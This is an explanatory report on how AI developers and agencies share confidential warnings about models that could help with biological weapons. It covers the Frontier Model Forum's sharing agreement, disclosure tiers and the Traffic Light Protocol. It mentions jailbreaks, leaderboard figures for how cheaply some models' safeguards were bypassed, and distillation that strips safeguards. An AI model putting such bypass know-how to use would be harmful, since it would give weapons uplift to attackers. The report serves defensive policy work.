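# Passing on confidential warnings about AI and biological weapons among developers and agencies

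## Why warnings about AI and biological weapons are hard to pass on

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, check whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon. Before release, they do this partly by red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from a model. After release, they watch for accounts that seek such help. In both cases, the concern is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model. A developer that finds a problem can fix its own model or close the account. But its competitors may have similarly capable models and not know about the problem, and a user whose account is closed can try another company. Government agencies and companies that make DNA to order may not know about the problem either.

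Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Biological misuse is one of the report's seven areas of harm. Anthropic passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", and hoped that other developers would learn to recognise similar patterns. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the five biological cases involved researchers whose work was potentially dual-use, meaning that it could serve beneficial purposes such as vaccines as well as harmful ones. A warning about such work may therefore cast suspicion on innocent people, as well as reveal information about biology.

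Onward sharing means that the first recipient of a confidential finding passes it to other companies or agencies. Each further disclosure may protect someone, but it also lets more people see sensitive information.

### Routes and contents

Warnings can pass between developers, between agencies, and in either direction between a developer and an agency. Voluntary promises cover the warnings that developers send, both to other developers and to agencies. In 2023 leading AI companies told the White House that they would work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) assesses sharing with companies and sharing with governments separately, and it counts sharing between companies only when it goes beyond public disclosure. At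 a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to share details unfit for publication with trusted actors such as their home governments.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, explains that the route between developers is legally more awkward because competitors who privately exchange commercially sensitive information can raise competition-law concerns. They can ease these concerns by sharing only what is necessary, or by going through a third party or a government. The promises also do not specify what a company must send, or when. For that reason, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 25 per cent on sharing with peers and governments.

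Agencies hold facts that developers lack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that relevant data is often classified, particularly data on states' use of AI, and that researchers who measure real uplift risk breaking national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers often test models on harmless stand-ins instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria. A developer may therefore learn that its model is good at the stand-in task without knowing how dangerous that is, while an official who could judge the danger isn't allowed to tell the developer. Agencies have a similar problem sharing information with each other, because their clearances and legal mandates differ. Some participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted the level of detail to vary with both clearance and mandate.

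The contents of a warning matter as much as its route. It may concern a model's capability, a weakness in its safeguards, a suspicious actor or a defensive fix. A warning about a capability is useful even if it is only a sentence or two long, because a competitor that knows which broad area of biology to examine can test its own model. Warnings about actors can be shared as indicators, which are concrete signs of misuse such as an internet address or an account pattern. A security team can search for these without knowing any biology.

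Fixes are usually easy to share too, since a developer can adopt a new filter without seeing the requests that led a rival to build it. But someone who knows how a detection system works may be better able to evade it, a problem Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call transferability in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*.

Weaknesses in a model's safeguards are the hardest to describe safely. Engineers who are told only that a bypass exists can do little to fix it. They want a working example so they can reproduce the fault and check the repair, but someone who meant to misuse the model would want the same example.

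### Information hazards in biology and in software

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) supplied the standard vocabulary for this problem. It defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough for a capable reader to work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even from public material, because an adversary has countless options to sift through and anyone who points out the most potent ones shortens the search.

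Editing out the technical detail of a warning therefore removes the data hazard but may leave the other two. A message that current models give real help with one named class of biological work contains no method, yet a hostile reader can learn from it where to start. This happened with biological weapons before AI was a concern. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites reporting that American concern over bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own programme.

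Withholding information also has drawbacks. Bostrom observed that clumsy attempts to suppress a secret draw attention to its value, and that secrecy policies have often served the people who run them. He thought the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist.

Much of the thinking about confidential warnings comes from computer security, where disclosure usually favours the defender. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates carry it to users. They add that attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so secrecy gives little protection. None of this holds reliably for pathogens. Some viruses, such as HIV, resist vaccination, and even an existing treatment must be manufactured and delivered through clinics. A method for causing harm remains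 usable until a defence is available.

A warning about an AI model can involve both computer security and biology. If it concerns a gap in the safeguards of a model that runs on a company's own servers, the company can fix the gap centrally, much as it would patch a website. The sender can then share details of the gap more freely. But the fix can't retrieve biological knowledge that has already leaked through the gap, and there is no similar point after which the sender can share that knowledge more freely.

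People who discover sensitive biological details should sometimes share them. In 2013 researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise, so they withheld its genetic sequence from public databases. Lewis and colleagues argue that this also severely limited the number of groups able to work on a countermeasure. The researchers' caution also delayed the discovery that the threat was smaller than it looked. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins.

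The same paper judges a 2001 experiment with mousepox differently. An Australian group had published a modification that let the virus kill vaccinated mice, and the fear was that a similar change might work with smallpox. The worst case was a catastrophe for civilisation, whereas for the toxin it was a new instrument of terror, so the argument for disclosure had to be stronger. The paper's general rule is to disclose in whatever way most disadvantages plausible bad actors relative to good ones. This favours intermediate measures, such as verifying who gets access, over simply publishing or keeping quiet.

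### How many recipients a warning can bear

A little arithmetic helps with the question of whom to tell. Suppose a sender gives a confidential warning to *n* recipients, and each leaks it with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A large group cannot be trusted to keep a warning confidential, even if each recipient can. If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 6 per cent with six recipients and about 45 per cent with sixty.

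Adding one more recipient to the existing *n* raises the chance of a leak by

[1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*+1)] − [1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*] = *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Let *H* be the harm that a leak would do and *B* the harm that the new recipient could prevent. The recipient is worth adding only if

*B* > *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* × *H*.

At *p* = 1 per cent, the sixth recipient adds about 0.95 percentage points of leak risk. If a leak would do a hundred times as much harm as that recipient could prevent, adding them just passes the test, but at *p* = 2 per cent it fails. Adding an organisation that can do nothing with the warning fails at any *p* above zero. The sixtieth recipient adds only 0.55 points, because the secret may well have leaked already. But the benefit will usually have shrunk too, because a sensible sender will have warned the most useful recipients first.

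The 1 per cent is an illustration, but *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) offers something closer to an estimate. It uses the same expression to model how long large conspiracies can last, with leak rates taken from three real secrets that insiders exposed: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, the Tuskegee syphilis study and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The rates ranged from about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year. For a 1 per cent chance of a leak each year, it takes 41 people with access to a warning at the higher rate and about 2,460 at the lower. In this model, the number of people who open the message inside each company matters as much as the number of companies. Grimes chose figures favourable to secrecy and left out discovery by outsiders, so a technical secret worth stealing from a company's network would be less safe than the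 model suggests.

A case from cybersecurity shows where the other assumptions fail. Microsoft runs a programme that gives vetted security firms details of flaws in its products under non-disclosure agreements, usually two weeks before the patch. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, Microsoft sent three notices about one flaw in its SharePoint software between 24 June and 7 July 2025, and attacks by Chinese groups began on 7 July (FDD, 2025). The attacks reached more than 400 servers, Paganini (2025) reported in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*. The timing raised suspicion of a leak, and Microsoft investigated.

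Microsoft then limited early access for participants in countries where "they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", as its spokesperson told Bloomberg Law (*Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). A firm under such a duty has a much higher *p* than other participants, whatever agreement it has signed. Several firms under the same law may all pass the secret on, so their leaks are not independent. Microsoft kept these firms in the programme but now gives them general written descriptions instead of working exploit code. This change lowered *H* in the formula and left *n* the same.

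Two more assumptions matter for biology. *H* is smaller when potential attackers already know the secret or could easily find it, a condition Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. They add that disclosure most helps attackers who can apply a finding but could not make it themselves. *B* may depend on who else receives the warning. Warning one DNA manufacturer achieves little if a dangerous customer can place the same order with another that has not been warned, so a sender may have to judge recipients as a group.

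### When any holder can publish

The leak model covers carelessness, theft and broken promises, but telling more people also adds a risk from those who act in good faith. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) opens with a group of scientists who have accidentally created a dangerous virus. Most think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

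In their model, every holder of a secret wants the common good, estimates the value of publishing with some random error, and publishes if the estimate is positive. If publishing is actually harmful, by an amount equal to one standard deviation of the error, a single holder will publish by mistake about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one holder does so is about 50 per cent with four holders and 82 per cent with ten. The formula is again 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now the probability of an honest mistake. In effect, whoever is most optimistic about publishing makes the decision, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

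Discussing the decision would help, but the holders may not know who the others are, and telling more people may be the act in dispute. Each holder can also correct for the curse individually, by requiring stronger grounds for acting when there are more holders. In one version of the model, where errors have a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold for acting rises from an estimated value of 0.54 with two holders to 1 with four. Holders can also defer to a vote or an institution. After two studies that some people thought could aid bioweapons development, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such content and seek outside advice.

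The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When any one holder of a warning can block an initiative, the most pessimistic holder decides, and too little gets done. Requiring everyone's consent before a warning is passed on would create this problem.

The serious objection to deferring to the group concerns whistle-blowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is far from clear that deferring to them would have led to a good outcome. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) adds that institutions such as treaty negotiations and drug trials already restrain many rash individual decisions. He thinks the curse deserves most attention for new technologies, under-regulated areas and small chances of enormous harm. AI-assisted biology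 fits that description well. The objection still has some force there, because an employee who believes that a developer is withholding a dangerous finding has a reason to go public if no agency will take the report in confidence.

### Sharing, reporting and response

Part of the confusion over channels for these warnings comes from using one term for several activities. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, separates three activities by timing, direction and purpose. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions, and supports collective learning and prevention. Incident reporting takes place within a set period after a defined event and normally runs one way, from a company to an authority that needs to oversee the field. Incident response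 starts once someone has identified an incident and aims to contain the damage in real time.

Suppose a developer catches a user who appears to be seeking help with a biological weapon. Closing the account and working with investigators counts as response, notifying the designated authority if the event meets a legal threshold counts as reporting, and telling competitors how the account behaved counts as sharing. A red-team finding that an unreleased model could help someone make such a weapon may not trigger a report, because nothing has happened yet. The Frontier Model Forum considers voluntary channels better suited to near-misses and early signals like this one, and its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange them.

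Voluntary channels are fragile, however, because companies withhold information if they expect sharing it to bring a penalty, a lawsuit or a commercial disadvantage. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* likewise saw strong reasons to suppress information where the law offers no protection from liability. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that taking part in a sharing scheme should not by itself trigger a duty to report. This conclusion suits its members, which are the companies such duties would bind. A badly drafted exemption could also let a developer warn its rivals about a danger without telling the regulator.

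The argument about timing is easier to accept. A useful incident report may have to wait for an analysis of causes, but competitors facing the same user need the pattern of account activity straight away, even if nobody yet knows what the user intended.

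## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share certain findings about serious risks, including biological weapons. The agreement gave rival developers a standing channel for confidential warnings about their models, though so far the channel links only companies.

### From informal briefings to a signed agreement

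Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Its mandate included setting up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page.

The Frontier Model Forum began with briefings on work that its members were publishing anyway. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions two examples. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and OpenAI had issued threat intelligence reports. Each time, the Forum helped to notify researchers at the other firms. The briefings alerted the right engineers to problems, but they could only cover findings that a member had decided to publish, and companies are least likely to publish their most worrying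 results in biology.

Members' technical experts and lawyers then spent about a year agreeing on what the companies could share and under what legal protections. The Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025. It covers major risks to national security and public safety, including advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum's six current members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers outside it include Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, as well as Mistral in France and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. To join, a company needs the resources to build frontier models or deploy them at scale, a documented record of safety work and a clear intention to contribute, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in its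 2025 financial year. Its board has one executive from each member.

### What members may send, and how they may use it

A finding has to fit one of three categories before it can travel through the channel:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that may compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as a jailbreak or corrupted training data.
- **Threats** are threats of unauthorised access to a model or manipulation of it. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they operate, and indicators of their activity.
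- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop a biological weapon.

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine ways recipients may use the information they receive. They may use it to detect threats, monitor for misuse, strengthen safeguards, and find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. They may use it for safety evaluations, safety research and safer model development, for example by generating artificial training data to close a known gap. They may also use it to write internal safety policies and prepare plans for incidents.

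These limits protect the sender. Suppose a company shares difficult virology questions that revealed a dangerous capability in its unreleased model, so that rivals can test their own models on them. A rival could also train on the questions, making its model better at virology and therefore more valuable and more dangerous. Competitors could infer from even a one-line warning that the sender has an advanced model on the way. A company that expected rivals to exploit such information would keep it to itself, and competition authorities might object to the exchange.

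The agreement's limits on using shared information are hard to enforce. A member that shares information can't inspect a rival's training runs, and an employee who has learned how capable a competitor's next model is can't forget it when planning a product launch. The Forum has published no procedure for checking that members comply.

All nine uses also take place inside the receiving company. None covers passing a warning to a government agency, a DNA manufacturer or a developer outside the Forum. Even the category for incidents concerns plans made in advance. A member that learns something from a rival that a DNA manufacturer needs to know would presumably have to ask the rival for permission to pass it on. The full agreement may deal with this, but the published terms provide only for the finder to share information with other members.

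### Where a suspicious user would fit

Most biological findings fit clearly into one of the three categories. A red-team result showing that a model gives real help with a weapon is a capability of concern. A jailbreak that gets past a model's biological safeguards is a vulnerability. Someone who breaks into another customer's account to ask about pathogens counts as a threat because they have gained unauthorised access.

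The agreement is hard to apply to a user who pays for an account, asks about pathogens in ordinary language and makes the developer suspect a harmful purpose. This person hasn't broken in or manipulated the model, and the model may not have shown any unexpected ability. Read literally, the agreement's definition of a threat covers attacks on models but not the use of a model to attack people. Other developers would still want to hear about such a user. Anthropic's five biological cases from 2026 were closer to this situation than to a break-in.

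The Forum appears to read its definition more broadly. The permitted uses include profiling "threat actors" and improving systems that detect potential misuse, neither of which would make much sense if members never told each other about misuse. Access is also arguably unauthorised whenever a user breaks the developer's terms of service, which generally forbid work on weapons. But that argument fails when a scientist's purpose is unclear, because the developer doesn't know whether the scientist has broken any terms.

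One advantage of a narrow definition of a threat is that it keeps companies from sharing the names of customers who have only asked awkward questions. Most people who ask about dangerous viruses have legitimate reasons, and a researcher could lose access to every leading model at once because of a mistaken warning. Members could reduce that risk by describing the behaviour without identifying the person. But a biological weapons programme may look much like a vaccine laboratory, so an anonymous description might lead members to flag many innocent people or nobody at all. The Forum could settle the matter by stating whether suspected misuse for large-scale harm counts as a threat, and how strong the suspicion must be before a member names anyone.

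### Reported results

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* is its fullest account of what members have exchanged. It reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, including guidance on model outputs and datasets for testing them.

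The work on dual-use prompts may be the most useful result for biology. A model that refuses every question about viruses is useless to vaccine researchers, so each company has to decide which questions its model should refuse. If companies decide differently, a user refused by one model can try the same question on another. Shared guidance helps companies make similar decisions without describing any particular user or discovery.

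By May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was reporting "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no examples. It has not published the text of the agreement, the number of warnings members have sent or how long recipients take to act on them. It also has not described a case in which a biological warning led a member to change its safeguards. The Forum's page *FMF Information Sharing* lists three public statements about the agreement, the latest of which is a brief from May 2026.

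Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an account of a particular case could reveal which model had which weakness, and attackers could try the same approach on other models. But an attacker would gain almost nothing from aggregate figures, such as the number of biological warnings members exchanged in a year or the typical repair time. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell how often members use the channel, and they have to rely on the word of an organisation that the members fund and govern.

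Independent tests show that safeguards still vary widely between members. FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, estimated what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. In its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 each failed for under $300. For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt gets past the chemical-weapons safeguards at 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The Google model's figure for biological weapons is 6.2 per cent.

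Google and OpenAI both belong to the Forum, but membership has not brought their defences to the same level. This doesn't prove that the sharing failed. The gap might have been wider without it, and a company that receives a warning can still decide that a rival's defence is too expensive or would block too many legitimate requests. No public term of the agreement obliges members to act on the information they receive.

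Recipients also need a way to judge which warnings are urgent. In November 2026 the Forum released a scale for this, but it covers only cyberattacks. It rates a jailbreak by the amount and range of capability it unlocks, and by how easy it is to use and to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared the scale with the severity ratings that security teams already use for software flaws. In *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the Forum invites comments until 21 December 2026. It also plans to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

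A biological version would be harder to build. Testers can run attack software in a closed network to see whether it works, but in biology they would have to rely on harmless stand-ins. Two companies could therefore reasonably rate the same jailbreak very differently.

### The campaign against model copying

In April 2026 some members began using the Forum for a more directly commercial problem. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through it to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The technique is common, but the companies object when competitors use it on their models in breach of the terms of service.

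The Forum's executive director gave Congress a safety argument for stopping distillation in June. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, explained that distillation can transfer a model's capabilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its maker releases it openly. The testimony concerned cyberattacks, but the argument applies partly to biology. A copier can collect only the answers the original model gives, so a model that refuses weapons questions passes on little forbidden detail. It may still pass on the general scientific skill that makes a model useful to someone planning a weapon.

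In *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies welcomed the cooperation as a strong first step. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai described it as an effort by rival American companies to curb Chinese competitors. Both descriptions may be accurate, because the same information can protect both safeguards and market share.

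The campaign is encouraging for biological warnings in one respect, because detecting copying requires companies to recognise suspicious patterns of account use. They would need to share the same kind of information about a user with harmful biological aims. If they can exchange it about copiers, the practical obstacles to exchanging it about such users are probably manageable.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have a stronger incentive to share warnings about model copying than about biological weapons. Each company loses money when a competitor copies its model, so each gains from a rival's tip. A biological warning mainly protects the public, while the company that sends it bears the legal and commercial risk. Members could therefore share often about copying and rarely about biology, and the Forum publishes no figures that would show whether they do. The campaign against copying also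 makes Chinese developers seem less likely to join the channel, although a biological warning could matter just as much for their models.

### Letting in other companies and governments

In February 2026, the Forum said it planned to try voluntary sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers, and to open further channels with governments and others. It also wanted to pass on tools too sensitive to publish. In May, it was still working on the expansion to other companies and exploring what it could appropriately share with governments. It has not named an outside company that takes part.

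Admitting more companies would somewhat increase the risk of a leak. If each recipient had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a warning, going from six recipients to ten would raise the overall chance from about 6 to about 10 per cent. Whether that is worthwhile depends on which four companies are added. A developer with many users and weak safeguards can prevent a great deal of harm by acting on a warning. A developer that publishes its models for anyone to download needs the warning before release, because it cannot fix copies people already have.

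Meserole told a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that policymakers should strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones, because building on relationships in which people already trust each other would be faster. Besides the Forum's agreement, many developers have voluntary links with the US government, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. Meserole also asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information they voluntarily give an agency might become public.

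A company may be willing to tell an official about a dangerous biological capability, but not if a journalist or competitor could later obtain what it shared. Clear rules on when such warnings can be released could therefore do more to get them to the government than another promise to cooperate.

Meserole's testimony points to a weakness in the case for relying on existing channels. He said that the cyber abilities of the newest models had followed a long-visible trend, yet policymakers had been relatively unaware of it. He saw this as a reason to strengthen the existing channels, but a critic could argue that those channels had not kept officials informed and that voluntary ties between companies and agencies need more formal backing. The Forum's agreement cannot have helped much, since it had no government participants.

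### Plans for a standards body

Three of the six members have meanwhile moved towards closer cooperation with each other. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI on 14 July 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

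OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in Washington that the three companies had by then been cooperating on safety for several weeks. According to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, Lehane considered collective safety more important than first obtaining an antitrust exemption. A bill before Congress would provide a limited exemption for sharing data on dangers including biological threats.

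The companies first wanted federal oversight of the new body, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. They then decided to go ahead without the government, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December they had not announced a launch.

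The plans include support for outside testing before a model's release, rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and qualifications for auditors. The working group had not decided whether the new body would run tests itself or leave them to CAISI, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. If the body ran the tests, it would hold many of the biological findings that the Forum's agreement treats as capabilities of concern. The companies would then have to decide whether to share a worrying result with only the model's developer, everyone in the new body, or all six Forum members.

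That decision would be awkward because the Forum's members disagree about the project. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Meta and many developers of open-source models will probably be left out of the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry fear that the standards could become a barrier to competitors. A person who had worked with the Forum doubted that such bodies necessarily solve anything, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to public concern. The incident rules could still help a regulator or a DNA manufacturer, but only if the reports reach someone outside the founding companies.

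### Is a narrow club the right design?

The main argument for keeping the Forum's channel small is trust. A company that reveals a weakness in its safeguards gives competitors something they could use against it, so it is more likely to share with a few firms that are taking the same risk. A narrow scope also puts the engineers who build safeguards in direct contact. They can ask follow-up questions and start on a repair the same day, whereas a warning sent to hundreds of organisations might sit in an inbox among irrelevant notices. The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague mandates can bury recipients in low-value information while failing to reach the people who need it most.

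These advantages apply mainly to technical details. The Forum could keep detailed warnings among its members and send other companies a line or two naming the area of biology to test. It has already proposed similar tiers of disclosure for results from biological safety tests.

Excluding other developers is risky because a malicious user whom all six members turn away can switch to a seventh company that never received the warning. Defenders of the restricted membership reply that outside companies may have weaker safety records and might mishandle sensitive material, which will be true in some cases. But the companies with the weakest safeguards may be the ones that most need the warning, and the Forum tends to keep them out by requiring a safety record.

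Another problem is that no outside body checks the members' decisions. Members decide what to send, how serious it is and whether to act on it, and their executives make up the Forum's board. An independent researcher who finds a flaw is not part of the channel and has to persuade a company to pass the finding on. This can be difficult, according to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, and found that even with those contacts, companies disputed how severe a flaw was, set their own timetables for repairs and did not guarantee that they would act.

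An independent reviewer bound to secrecy could examine the records once a year and publish how many biological warnings members sent, how many led to a repair and how long the repairs took. This would give outsiders some evidence that the channel works, without a regulator reading each warning as it arrives. The companies' best argument against including a regulator is that members would be more cautious about what they admit, but under a yearly review they could still speak frankly to each other.

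## Rules for how much detail a warning may carry and how far it may travel

A company passing on a warning must decide how much detail to include and how far recipients may share it. Removing detail and restricting the readership both reduce the risk, but a restriction works only if recipients follow it, while removing detail limits the damage even if the warning leaks. The Frontier Model Forum has published biology-specific guidance on content. The best-developed rules on readership come from cybersecurity and American intelligence agencies.

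### Three tiers of detail

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) appeared ten days before the sharing agreement was announced. It covers reports on biological safety tests, including benchmarks, red-teaming exercises and uplift studies. Many warnings about a model's abilities begin as results from such tests, so the tiers can also guide what goes into a warning.

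Tier 1 is the information a developer can publish. It includes the research question, the general field (virology, for example), the type of test, the expertise of any participants, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. A report on a benchmark should also include one sample question, without hazardous specifics such as the name of the virus.

Tier 2 is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers, other developers and important suppliers. They can see detailed methods and results, the techniques testers used to draw out the model's full ability, and full threat models, which set out who might cause harm and how. If the potential harm is very great, though, the Forum would keep most of the threat model private even from this group.

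Tier 3 covers specific ways of exploiting a model, the training data that made the model better at biology tests, and private test datasets. This information should go only to those who need it to make a decision, such as the model's developer, an evaluator or a national security agency. A warning that a model can be exploited may go to the trusted networks in Tier 2 if it reveals neither the model nor the method.

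The Forum suggests that a developer could share details of a vulnerability more widely after patching it, or after a preset period such as 12 months. The time limit works poorly for a model that people have downloaded, because their copies may still have the flaw a year later.

The tiers are precautionary, allowing information to reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this will not create a hazard. Lewis and colleagues agree that doubt about a hazard usually calls for caution, because underestimating it does more harm than overestimating it. Delaying a scientific paper for a few months while experts settle the matter may do little harm, but delaying a warning that long leaves other companies' models exposed.

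### Attention hazards and telling silences

The Forum wants to prevent both leaks of technical detail and attention hazards, in which merely pointing out a dangerous possibility creates a risk. Bostrom observed that the more closely defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions may be to an adversary. Lewis and colleagues give the example of Japan, which took Western powers' renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol as a sign that those powers thought the weapons useful. This inspired Japan's own programme, even though the treaty did not explain how to make such weapons.

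The Forum advises against drawing attention to models that are both good at producing harmful information and poorly protected. It also accepts that a developer may want to withhold which branch of biology it tested, though this would normally be public.

Eight of the eighteen kinds of information can change tier depending on what the tests find. If a model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want the developer to publish more, so that outsiders can check the claim. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the developer might publish only an overall risk level.

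Adjusting disclosure to the result can reveal the result. If a developer names the models it tested in every report except the worrying ones, careful readers can infer from a missing name that it found something worrying. Developers could avoid this by deciding what they will publish before they run a test, as Lewis and colleagues recommend for hazardous research generally. But committing early leaves a developer less free to react to an unexpected result.

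The guidance also gives conflicting advice on whether to name a model that is already in public use and has a serious flaw. One passage favours naming it because outside security experts can then help. Another says that a developer should not publicly identify a model with an exploitable flaw that could significantly increase biological risk. For a warning, the safer reading is to name the model to those who can repair it and tell the public afterwards.

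Experts consulted by the Forum disagreed about whether developers should publish the techniques that draw out a model's full ability. Many wanted them published, since a test result means little if nobody knows how hard the testers tried. Others feared that the techniques would help people misuse the model. The Forum put the techniques in Tier 2 and suggested that developers could still publish the number of hours spent or the general approach.

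### The Traffic Light Protocol

None of these tiers specifies what a recipient should do with a message after reading it. In cybersecurity, senders usually handle this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that show how widely a recipient may share a message. FIRST, a global association of security teams, published the current version in August 2022.

| Label | Who may see the message |
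|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients, such as the people present at a meeting |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the sender chooses a warning's label and can add further restrictions. A recipient who wants to share the warning more widely than the label allows must first get the sender's explicit permission. A sender would use the CLEAR label for general guidance. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) put that label on its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025), which introduces guidance for AI companies on voluntarily sharing security information.

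The labels need adapting for biology. If the sender of a GREEN message does not define the community, recipients should assume it means people who work in cyber defence. A biological warning could therefore reach thousands of network security staff, while a recipient might hesitate to show it to a DNA manufacturer. AMBER allows sharing with an organisation's clients, but "clients" means those who receive cybersecurity services from it, so a DNA manufacturer would not normally be covered. A developer can solve both problems by naming the intended readers in a note beside the label.

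An AMBER message can also travel further than its sender expects. According to CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), the "clients" of a government agency that receives one can include national security partner agencies and regional governments. The agency should change the label to AMBER+STRICT before passing the message to them. Otherwise each client could pass it to its own clients, and the message would in effect become GREEN. A developer that wants a warning to stay inside one agency needs to mark it AMBER+STRICT from the start.

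No law enforces the labels. According to the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024), the US government follows them on cybersecurity information that others share voluntarily, unless doing so would conflict with law or policy. The labels don't affect freedom-of-information laws, so a company that labels its warning may still fear that an agency will have to release it. They also set no rules for storage or encryption, so an employee could keep a RED message on an unprotected laptop without breaking the protocol.

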